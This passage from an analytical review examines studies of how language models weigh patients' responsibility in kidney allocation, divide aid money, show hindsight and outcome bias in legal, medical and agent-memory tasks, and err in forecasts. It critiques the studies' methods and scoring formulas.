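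Models also reacted more strongly than people to the patient's ignorance. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a commitment to informed choice, which makes sense for the disease and the lost kidney but less sense for the habit, because someone who doesn't know that smoking can damage the kidneys still chooses to smoke. People's ratings for the habit hardly changed, while the models' ratings fell by 2.5 points, as if they had answered a question about the harm instead.

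The contrast with people is slightly smaller than Hosseini and colleagues suggest. They describe the human differences as non-significant, but Chan and colleagues report that people found patients who knew the risk significantly more at fault than the others. When allocating help, however, people favoured the patient without the habit about equally often whether the other patient had known the risk (71%) or could easily have learned of it (70%), and less often only when the information was hard to get.

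Hosseini and colleagues added cases in which a person or an AI agent had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe for their kidneys. The models treated these patients much like those who had no access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

### "Fault" and "responsibility"

Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that models assign "fault" less readily than "responsibility", and that people do not. This comparison is weak because the two words appeared in different experiments, with different scales and patients. Every patient in the fault question had given up the habit, while half of those in the responsibility question had continued.

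A closer comparison includes only patients who had stopped and, for the fault question, only those who had also known the risk. With both scales converted to 0–100, the models averaged 48 for responsibility and 47 for fault, while people averaged 54 and 70. On these figures, the word "fault" did not make the models more lenient, and people gave higher ratings for fault than for responsibility. The comparison is still imperfect because the responsibility question did not say what the patient had known. To isolate the effect of the word, an experiment would have to change only that word.

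### The effect of reasoning

In the seven models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning raised average responsibility ratings on the five-point scale by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 for not being selected. It also raised the share of random allocations from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues therefore say that reasoning widens the gap between the models' responsibility ratings and their allocations.

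Reasoning did not make the models' allocations more like people's, and the change it did produce came mainly from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the patient without the habit in 32.8% of trials before reasoning was turned on and 1.7% after, while GPT-5.4 mini went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose that patient in at most 5% of trials in either mode, so their rates had little room to fall.

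The researchers also examined written reasoning or explanations from five configurations. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient highly responsible and still decided randomly. In 97% of these, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility but cited fairness or equal treatment as a reason to set it aside. This percentage is rough because the researchers sorted the texts by keyword search. The justification a model gives may also differ from what produced its choice.

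### Dividing money among people in need

Models do count past conduct when the scarce help is money. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide to their length and content. The requests varied the cause of the need and, through the person's name, their apparent race and gender.

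In one request, someone needs help with the month's rent. Depending on the version, the person:

- gives no particular cause
- lost the job after months of weak sales
- quit in the hope of finding better work
- lost the job after missing shifts because of drinking
- lost it because of drinking, but is now in treatment and has been sober for over 30 days.

The models rated single requests, ranked groups of them and divided $10,000 among up to five people. They had to answer with numbers only, and Lukk turned off or minimised their reasoning. In some groups, called transparent, the requests differed only in the detail under test. In disguised groups, the people also had different stories, which made the comparison harder to spot.

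Five requests for money were identical except for the cause of the need, and an equal split would have given each $2,000. On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had made an ordinary choice that went wrong, who received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Requests that described an effort to change received $795 more on average, although Grok 4.20 inflated this figure by giving them $3,508 more.

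Race and gender mattered much less. In transparent groups, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gaps were $36 for race and $25 for gender. In disguised groups, equal splits were much rarer, and the average gaps were $121 for race and $102 for gender. When the cause of the need differed, the median model split the money equally only 3% of the time, even in transparent groups.

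A person's control over their misfortune therefore affects their share. Lukk designed the causes to differ in control because research on welfare attitudes finds that the public judges claimants partly by whether they could have avoided their need. But Lukk did not ask the models to rate how much control each person had. Control also cannot explain the whole pattern, since quitting a job is at least as voluntary as losing one through drinking. The extra penalty for drinking suggests moral disapproval, or an expectation that the money would do less good.

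The amounts also depended on the instructions, which told the models to divide the money by "funding priority". Lukk tried other wordings on some of the disguised groups. The median gap between outside causes and ordinary bad choices was $165 with the original wording, $280 with a prompt that mentioned who would benefit most, and $381 with one that mentioned who was most deserving. Lukk did not give the same requests to people, so the study cannot show whether models penalise avoidable need more or less than people do.

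### Rejecting desert or avoiding discrimination

Hosseini and colleagues think the models' kidney decisions reflect a stable commitment to fair procedure. On this reading, the models recognise responsibility but reject the idea that a responsible patient deserves a smaller chance. Post-training may instead have made them less likely to treat people differently when doing so looks like discrimination. That effect might disappear when the same choice looks like an ordinary decision about priorities.

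Hosseini and colleagues accept that training probably contributes, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation because the models call the use of past behaviour unfair and defend this in their reasoning. This argument does not distinguish between the two readings, because a model trained to avoid discrimination would presumably also have learned to call it unfair and to give reasons against it.

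In the kidney case, the models preferred the other patient about three times as often when the patient had known the risk as when the patient had not. This counts against a complete rejection of desert, because knowing the risk should not matter if past conduct has no bearing on the allocation.

Lukk's results are even harder to reconcile with a general rejection of desert, especially those for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without extended reasoning, the model did not follow the same rule for kidneys and money. It decided randomly in every kidney trial about smoking, but it gave more money to people whose need had an outside cause than to people who had made a bad choice.

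The explicitness of the comparison cannot fully explain the difference. In Lukk's transparent groups, only the cause varied, so it was as noticeable as the habit in the kidney cases. The tasks also differ in other ways. Unlike money, a kidney cannot be divided, a refused patient is likely to die, and the kidney questions explicitly raised fairness. These surrounding questions had some effect, since the share of random allocations fell from 83% to 64% when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation.

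An earlier kidney study also suggests that the refusal depends on the setting. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described pairs of patients by details such as age, drinking and number of dependants, and did not ask about responsibility. When only drinking differed, the models mostly favoured the lighter drinker. In another comparison that combined age, drinking and general health, many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people did the reverse. The models rarely took the option to flip a coin.

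The wording of that option does not explain the contrast. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" for five of their models, the share choosing it fell only from 79.3% to 73.5%. The patients' prospects explain the contrast better. A heavy drinker may benefit less from a transplant, and Dickerson and colleagues did not say the patients had equal prospects, so their models may have been predicting medical benefit. The studies also shared only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and newer training may have changed the others.

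In another of their results, the models often did not let other considerations, such as dependent children, outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes in some cases that divided human respondents. This is harder to explain medically, because a criminal record does little to predict how well a kidney will work. The models' choices might reflect the danger to other people, but they might also reflect a judgment about who deserves to live.

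Together, these studies favour the narrower reading that the models resist using past behaviour when it is presented as the sole basis for a life-or-death choice, but use it more readily elsewhere. To test this directly, an experimenter could include the drinking history in an ordinary patient profile, state that both patients have the same prospects, and ask only who should get the kidney. If the models often opted to choose at random, that would support a real commitment to equal chances.

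### Whether past behaviour should count

A model that disagrees with most people is not necessarily wrong. The human answers came from 445 people recruited online, and Chan and colleagues say that such surveys cannot establish who should get a kidney. They also note that the official US system relies mainly on biological and administrative facts, such as age, antigen levels and time on the waiting list. A model that ignores blame is closer to that system in this respect than most of the respondents were.

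The case for counting past behaviour rests largely on fairness to the other patient. People who take avoidable risks and keep their full claim to treatment may impose unfair costs on others, as Davies, De Marco and colleagues explain (*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on responsibility and healthcare, 2024). A related view, luck egalitarianism, holds that inequalities due purely to luck are unjust, but those that reflect choices people are responsible for can be justified (Shaw, *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*). *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) discusses a well-known application by Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler, who argued in 1991 that it may be fair to give people with alcohol-related liver failure lower priority for a transplant.

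Another argument for favouring patients who are not responsible for their illness is that the rule, if widely known, might discourage dangerous habits. Chan and colleagues add that hospitals could lose public trust if their policies differ too much from local moral opinion. They reject the objection that lower priority amounts to punishment, because the doctor refuses one patient only to treat another and need not condemn anyone.

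People who judge each decision only by its future results have no reason to consider past behaviour when two patients will benefit equally. Luck also makes it harder to hold someone responsible for a disease than for a habit. Two people may smoke equally heavily for decades, and only one may become ill, for reasons neither could control. The one who becomes ill might also have developed the disease without smoking.

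Doctors would also have to find out who was responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest presuming responsibility and letting patients argue for exceptions, but a sick patient may struggle to do so. *The ethics of making patients responsible* objects that such a policy would require doctors to blame their patients, which conflicts with the ethical basis of the doctor-patient relationship.

Another criticism is that counting responsibility makes it too easy to abandon people who are very badly off. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility*, consider the reply that responsibility may affect priority only if nobody who is responsible falls below an acceptable minimum. A simple minimum of this kind cannot settle the kidney case, because whichever patient goes without a kidney will probably die.

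Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether drinking should affect who gets a kidney. A model's inconsistency is easier to criticise. If a model calls it unfair to consider someone's drinking when allocating a kidney, but cuts the same person's rent money because they drink, it should be able to identify a relevant difference between the cases.

### A patient who did nothing wrong

A respondent can give the kidney to the non-smoker without believing in a just world. They may think only that someone who knowingly took a risk should bear more of the resulting burden when it would otherwise fall on someone else, just as the driver who ignored the warning sign might owe the cost of her rescue without deserving a broken leg. Nearly everyone who would favour the non-smoker would still treat the smoker if there were two kidneys. Davies and colleagues know of nobody who has argued that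 people ought to suffer poor health for their choices even when helping them would burden no one.

The two beliefs can still influence each other. *Agency, justice, and morality* (Andrade, 2026) reviews research linking just-world belief to harsher judgments of ill people, and argues that this belief can support giving lower priority to illnesses that seem self-inflicted. But the patient in these experiments really had taken a risk, so a respondent who believes in a just world may give the same answer as one who only wants to share costs fairly.

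Cases in which the patient did nothing to cause the illness would help to separate just-world thinking from fairness about avoidable costs. According to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, just-world theory predicts that people will blame innocent victims too, though less than victims who seem to have contributed to their suffering. Fairness about avoidable costs gives no reason to blame innocent victims.

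Existing experiments on people could serve as templates for testing language models. Braman and Lambert (2001), in *Punishing individuals for their infirmities*, asked participants for their impressions of someone with terminal cancer, told half of them that the person was partly responsible for the illness, and measured participants' belief in a just world. Depalma and Madey (1999), in *Perceived patient responsibility and belief in a just world affect helping*, gave participants a real opportunity to help a patient, which tests behaviour as well as opinion.

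To test a language model, the experimenter could adapt the paired stories about the driver and the falling tree. The new stories would describe a woman with an inherited kidney disease, and again only one version would mention that she cheated her brother out of an inheritance. If the model gave her a smaller chance of a kidney in that version, it would be letting her character decide who gets help. This would not show just-world belief, since the model might think that bad people should get less without thinking that they usually do. To test for that belief, the experimenter would also have to ask the model whether she deserved the disease.

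Another pair of descriptions would leave out the inheritance and vary only whether she is ill. If the model judged her character to be worse when she was ill, it would match what Lerner and Simmons observed in people who watched an innocent victim suffer. Liu's models did the opposite with the student whose classmate broke her iPad, but no one was responsible for this woman's illness, so a model might judge her differently.

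## Judging a decision by its result

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that 92% of patients survive, and the patient dies. A relative who concludes from the death that the recommendation was a mistake shows outcome bias. This resembles just-world thinking, because in both, people infer from a bad result that something was wrong with a person. But outcome bias doesn't require a belief that people get what they deserve. The relative may only believe that a good decision would have ended well.

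Outcome bias and just-world belief can lead to blaming different people. Someone who believes in a just world might blame the patient for his own death and find no fault with the surgeon. Outcome bias also occurs where no one could deserve the result, such as in a choice between two computer programs. But it can lead to a just-world judgment, because someone who treats a bad result as proof of a bad choice can easily conclude that the person who made the choice deserved the result.

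### The original experiments on people

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, but they rated the doctor's thinking higher when the patient lived. Those who were asked said results should not affect such ratings.

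Baruch Fischhoff tested hindsight bias in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). Participants read about events such as a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated how likely each of several endings had been. Those who were told that a particular ending had occurred gave it a higher probability than those told nothing, even when that ending was false. They were mostly unaware that this information had affected their judgment.

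Hindsight bias can produce outcome bias, because a doctor looks careless if a patient's death seems to have been predictable. But a person might think less of the doctor even without hindsight bias, when they put the risk at 8% both before and after the operation. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes hindsight bias as robust, with evidence from different age groups and cultures, and notes that safety experts see it as an obstacle to learning from accidents.

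In the scheme that Fettach and De Bie use for news articles, a writer shows bias by presenting a policy's failure as something anyone could have foreseen. The writer may still say that the policy's critics proved right, provided the article acknowledges that analysts disagreed at the time.

### Hindsight in legal judgments

In their workplace tests, Malberg and colleagues found some hindsight bias in all 20 models, with an average score of 0.33, where zero means no bias. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.53, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17.

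An earlier experiment compared models directly with people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated a study by Kneer and Skoczeń with four models: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B. Each model first read about a risky act and estimated the probability of harm. It then learned whether the harm had occurred and rated six things: the probability of harm, how little reason the person had to expect a safe result, recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

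Each model's first estimates stayed in the conversation, so it could have repeated them. Before the outcome was revealed, the two groups of answers were similar for every model except Llama. Afterwards, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave clearly higher ratings on all six questions when harm had occurred.

The researchers measured these effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. The largest effect in people was 0.83, while the effects in GPT-4, Claude and Llama ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed large effects only on the two probability questions, and just 28 of its 100 answers were usable.

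These figures exaggerate the contrast because a model's answers vary less than those of a group of people, and a smaller spread makes d larger. In this experiment, the average spread was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people. With the models' spread, the largest human effect would have been about 1.5 instead of 0.83. The smaller spread therefore explains part of the difference, but it can't explain effects of 4 or 5.

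### Moral luck

Almeida and colleagues illustrate the problem with two friends, John and Paul, who drive home equally drunk. John hits and severely injures a pedestrian, while Paul gets home without incident. Philosophers call it moral luck when the blame a person deserves depends on something they did not control, such as whether a pedestrian was in the road.

If respondents read about only one driver, they may blame John more because hindsight makes his accident seem more likely. A second experiment therefore presented both outcomes together, which made it obvious that the risk was the same. Ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence then differed only slightly between the outcomes, but ratings of blame and punishment still differed more.

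GPT-4 showed this pattern in an extreme form. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 valid trials, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence did not differ significantly. It nevertheless assigned much more blame and punishment when harm had occurred. Claude 2.1 also became more consistent about carelessness and less consistent about blame, as its effect sizes show:

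| What Claude 2.1 rated | Outcomes shown separately | Outcomes shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of reason to expect a safe result | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Deserved punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

The comparison did not help Llama 2, whose effects grew on every question except the one about the person's reasons. Gemini Pro showed no significant differences, but it again gave few usable answers (27 of 100).

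Rating the same act as more negligent because of its result is an error, since negligence depends on the risk the person took. It is less clear that blaming John more than Paul is an error. According to *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a reckless driver who kills someone is guilty of something worse than an equally reckless driver who kills no one. Followers of Kant hold that both are guilty only of reckless driving. The essay rejects both views and argues that some reckless driving is as bad as manslaughter even if nobody dies. On this last view, GPT-4 should have blamed Paul as much as John.

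The punishment question is one of the few in which researchers have asked models directly what someone deserves. GPT-4's answers imply that what someone deserves can depend on luck, but they don't imply a just-world belief, such as that John had the accident because he was a bad person or that the pedestrian had earned the injury.

The models in this experiment are now old, and the evidence from later ones is indirect. In Oguz's study, DeepSeek-V3 was less likely to blame a delivery driver who had been using a phone if the driver died in the crash, but sympathy for the driver may have outweighed any tendency to judge carelessness by its result.

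### Hindsight in medical records

A model that reviews a doctor's decision usually sees the whole patient record, including what happened afterwards. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) found that when models saw complete clinical timelines, their judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) shows how this can affect a model's own clinical decisions. The study assessed decisions at particular moments in a patient's care. When models received the record step by step, the study assigned 4,321 failure tags, 627 of them for claims that the evidence available at that moment did not support. When models received the complete record, it assigned 5,700 tags, 1,622 of them for unsupported claims. Unsupported claims account for about 72% of the increase, though some may have been inventions rather than hindsight.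 The study counted hindsight separately, but only when a model explicitly used later evidence, so it probably missed some cases.

Using later evidence is reasonable if the question is what illness the patient had. It becomes a mistake when the question is what the doctor should have concluded on the first day. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a design that keeps these questions apart. Models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read short everyday scenarios, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated probabilities under four conditions:

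- The model doesn't know what happened and makes a prediction.
- It learns the outcome and has to set it aside, predicting from the situation alone.
- It learns the outcome and reconstructs its prediction without an instruction to set the outcome aside.
- It learns the outcome and then answers the original question again.

In the last condition, the model should answer close to 100%, because it knows that the event happened. A large rise from the first condition to the last is therefore correct. Hindsight shows up as a rise from the first condition to the second, averaged over the two outcomes:

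b = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

F is the original prediction and H is the reconstructed one. Suppose a model first gives two outcomes probabilities of 60% and 20%. When it is told that the first outcome happened, its reconstructed prediction for that outcome is 70%. When it is told in a separate conversation that the second happened, its reconstructed prediction for that one is 35%. Then b = ½ × (10 + 15) = 12.5 percentage points.

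People can't unlearn an outcome, but a user can ask a model the question in a new conversation without mentioning the outcome. This works for a private medical case, but less well for a famous event that the model may remember from training.

A study of doctors could serve as a template for testing models as reviewers. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors a psychiatric case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident. A model's criticism of the earlier care should be the same for all three.

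### A lesson written after bad luck

Outcome bias does practical harm when it changes the next decision. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* gives the example of an animal that recovers after treatment. The vet may credit the treatment, although the animal might have recovered without it, and treat later patients the same way.

Some AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, face a similar risk because they write lessons from past runs and read them before new ones. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons lead agents to make bad decisions after bad luck. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that differed only in their recorded reliability.

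In one task, an agent has to make a backup with one of two tools, Ellery or Aldous. Ellery has succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs (85%) and Aldous in 196 of 365 (54%). They cost the same, and someone has to repeat a failed run by hand. According to the log, failures are independent one-off events.

In the scripted previous run, the agent chooses Ellery because it is more reliable, which is a good decision. Nakayashiki wrote two versions of the run, one in which Ellery succeeds and one in which it fails because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from one version, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. ReasoningBank uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure.

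After the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool when a backup fails. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and this lesson, and had to choose which tool to call first in a new run. It chose Aldous, explaining that Ellery had just failed and that the saved guidance was to fall back to the alternative. When the model received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, it chose Ellery.

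The failure barely changed the evidence. Ellery's record went from 309 successes in 365 runs to 309 in 366, which is still 84%. Nakayashiki had designed every task so that the better tool would remain better after any single result.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. When the better tool had failed by chance and the models had a lesson drawn from that failure, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. When they instead had an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success, they chose the worse tool in 0.4% of runs in each case. The models knew about the failure in all three conditions, so the failure alone can't explain the difference.

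Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts the corresponding difference after a success. If Y is the percentage of runs in which the model chose the worse tool, then:

effect = (Y after failure, lesson − Y after success, lesson) − (Y after failure, irrelevant note − Y after success, irrelevant note)

With the experiment's averages, this is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. Nakayashiki fixed the tasks and the analysis before collecting these answers, so the result did not come from choosing the most striking of several analyses.

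It is less certain whether the lessons themselves show outcome bias. Qwen's advice is sensible if a tool fails and the agent can still try another in the same run. The mistake was to apply it to the first choice in a new run. In another task, Grok 4.7 wrote a lesson that criticised the original decision. The better tool had succeeded 86% of the time and the worse one 66%, but Grok called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check" and warned against choosing by long-run averages alone. This lesson is much closer to outcome bias because it treats one unlucky result as evidence against a sound method.

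The experiment can't show how often each kind of mistake occurred. The failure lessons also had almost no effect unless the previous run had failed. After a successful run, models given these lessons chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A note that repeated that the run had failed, without giving advice, might have had some of the same effect, but Nakayashiki did not test one.

### When it is rational to learn from one failure

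A single failure can be a good reason to change tools if it suggests that something has broken. Suppose the backup log had not mentioned that failures were independent. Suppose also that Ellery succeeds 85% of the time when it is working, always fails when it is broken, and would stay broken until the next run. If q is the probability that it was broken before the previous run, the probability that it is broken after one failure is:

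P(broken given failure) = q / [q + (1 − q) × 0.15]

If q is 2%, the probability that Ellery is broken is about 12%. Ellery then has a 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 75% chance of succeeding next time, still much better than Aldous's 54%. If q is 10%, the probability that Ellery is broken rises to about 43% and its chance of success falls to 49%, so switching to Aldous would be right. The break-even value of q is about 8%.

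This argument for switching doesn't apply when failures are independent, because a failure is then evidence about the next run only through its tiny effect on the long-run record. Nakayashiki included a statement of independence in half of the tasks. The lesson had an effect of 4.2 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18.1 points in the other half. The 4.2 points are the clearest evidence of error. Much of the larger effect might reflect a reasonable suspicion that the tool had a fault.

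That defence has limits. Even without the statement, the tools' records had been stable for months according to the log, and both tools were operational that day according to the prompt, so it is hard to justify assuming a high risk of breakdown. And models given an irrelevant note almost never switched after the same failure. If the failure had been a good reason to suspect a fault, they should have switched too.

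The lesson contained no new observations, since the model that wrote it had seen only a run that the reader already had information about. But the reader was told only that its notes came from earlier runs, so it may have treated them as evidence from wider experience. A person who finds a colleague's warning beside a machine might do the same. The independence statement may also have worked partly as a hint to ignore the failure. The two halves of the experiment used different tasks, so the comparison between them is only descriptive.

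### Differences between models and instructions

Results varied widely between models around the 11.6% average. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, not to treat one outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single neutral one, which told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change.

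The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original lesson | Lesson with added sentences | Lesson from neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
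| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that the choice had been sound and that about one failure in eight runs was to be expected. But each model read only its own lessons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models that never switched wrote better lessons or read them more carefully. Giving one model's lessons to another would distinguish these explanations.

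The models' general tendency to obey notes explains only some of the results. In another condition, the note told the model to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max often obeyed. Kimi K3 never did, and Grok 4.7 did in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both switched tools in more than a tenth of runs after reading their own lessons from a failure. Advice that seems to come from experience can apparently influence a model that ignores a command given without a reason.

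Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' later choices. In other versions of the scripted run, the agent chose the worse tool and succeeded by luck. Models then chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of runs with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. After subtracting the corresponding difference for failures, the effect was 0.2 percentage points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to learning from a lucky success, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 runs.

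People in Baron and Hershey's experiments credited decisions for good results and blamed them for bad ones, so this asymmetry needs an explanation. One possible explanation is the wording of ReasoningBank's failure instruction, under which the writer must work out why the run failed and how to prevent it from happening again. This wording implies that something was wrong with the run, much as an observer who believes in a just world assumes that a victim did something wrong. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log contains an obvious reason not to recommend the worse tool. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent explained its good decisions but gave no reason for its bad ones.

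The neutral instruction reduced the error more than the added sentences did, which fits this explanation. But it changed two things, the separate treatment of failures and the option to recommend no change, so either change could explain the larger reduction. Among the six most affected models, the added sentences clearly helped three and the neutral instruction helped five. Neither helped Mistral Large 4.

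Both changes could also have a drawback. All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so ignoring them was always the best policy. An instruction that stops a model from overreacting to bad luck might also stop it from noticing that a tool has really broken. Nakayashiki did not test this.

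## Forecasts and risk estimates

People also ask models for forecasts, such as whether a new shop will survive its first year. In psychology, optimism means overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating the chance of bad ones. Just-world belief would make forecasts depend on character, raising the predicted chance of success for good people and lowering it for bad people. An optimist would overestimate even a cruel shopkeeper's chances. A model's forecasts could therefore be too optimistic without showing a just-world bias.

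### How well models forecast

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgment about one-off events.

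The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. A second objection is that forecasters could have done well on market questions by copying the market price, which they receive with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than this price and that none had reliably beaten it.

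*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their average lead was 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals each still outscored every individual bot.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He considers it an open question how well AI handles conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. People seeking advice often need such forecasts, for example when deciding whether to open a shop.

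High accuracy does not rule out optimism. Common measures of accuracy penalise a forecast equally for being ten points too high or ten points too low, so they don't show which way a model errs. Many forecasting questions, such as which of two teams will win, also have no good or bad outcome, so a model could forecast them well and still be too hopeful about a user's exam.

### Separate estimates of success and failure

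Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure the direction of models' errors. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, everyday tasks, health habits, work projects and public policy. In one, a person has started exercising at home three times a week. The first two weeks have gone well, but the person's schedule sometimes changes unpredictably. The model estimates how likely the person is to keep exercising and, separately, how likely the person is to stop. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models each question five to ten times.

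Their score, which they call Skew, compares the estimate for success (s⁺) with the estimate implied by the answer about failure:

score = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

Without the brackets, this is s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, the paired-probability score. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

The paper's opening example shows the problem with this interpretation. A model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The score is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimistic, although 15% is a low estimate of a start-up's chance of failure. Swapping the two estimates, to a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure, would produce the same score.

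A little algebra explains why. Let p be the true chance of success in per cent. Let a be the amount by which the model inflates whichever outcome the question mentions, and b the amount by which it favours success over failure. Then:

s⁺ = p + a + b

s⁻ = (100 − p) + a − b

score = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100 = 2a

A score that adds a model's percentage estimates for success and failure, then subtracts 100, misses optimism that raises the first estimate and lowers the second by the same amount. Suppose the true chance of success is 60%. An optimistic model that answers 75% for success and 25% for failure scores zero. A model that answers 65% and 45% scores +10, which counts as optimistic even though it overestimated both outcomes by five points.

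The score therefore measures whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low in total, not whether it rates good outcomes as too likely. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, would raise both estimates and so produce a positive score, although Cho and Koshiyama say that their design separates it from optimism.

### What the 16 models answered

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two negative scores were −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores depended much more on the model than on the language of the question.

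Cho and Koshiyama also report, from a smaller number of runs, how far six models' average estimates for success and failure were from 50%. The table converts these differences back into averages.

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Success minus failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 |
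| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 |

These averages don't support the label "optimistic". Cho and Koshiyama define classical optimism as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and none of the six models fits that definition. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit their definition of pessimism, yet both count as optimistic in the main results. Haiku also favoured failure slightly more than Sonnet did, although the paper describes the two as having opposite biases.

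Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of this problem. They say GPT-5.4-mini inflates its estimates for both outcomes instead of favouring the good one, but they still count it among the 14 optimistic models. They also conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges risks almost accurately. That conclusion requires the true average chance of success to be 50%, but the scenarios are invented and have no true probabilities.

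Comparisons between models are safer because all of them judged the same scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini rated success 9.2 points more likely than Gemini Pro 3.1 did, and failure about equally likely, so its forecasts were more optimistic. The data can't show which model was more accurate.

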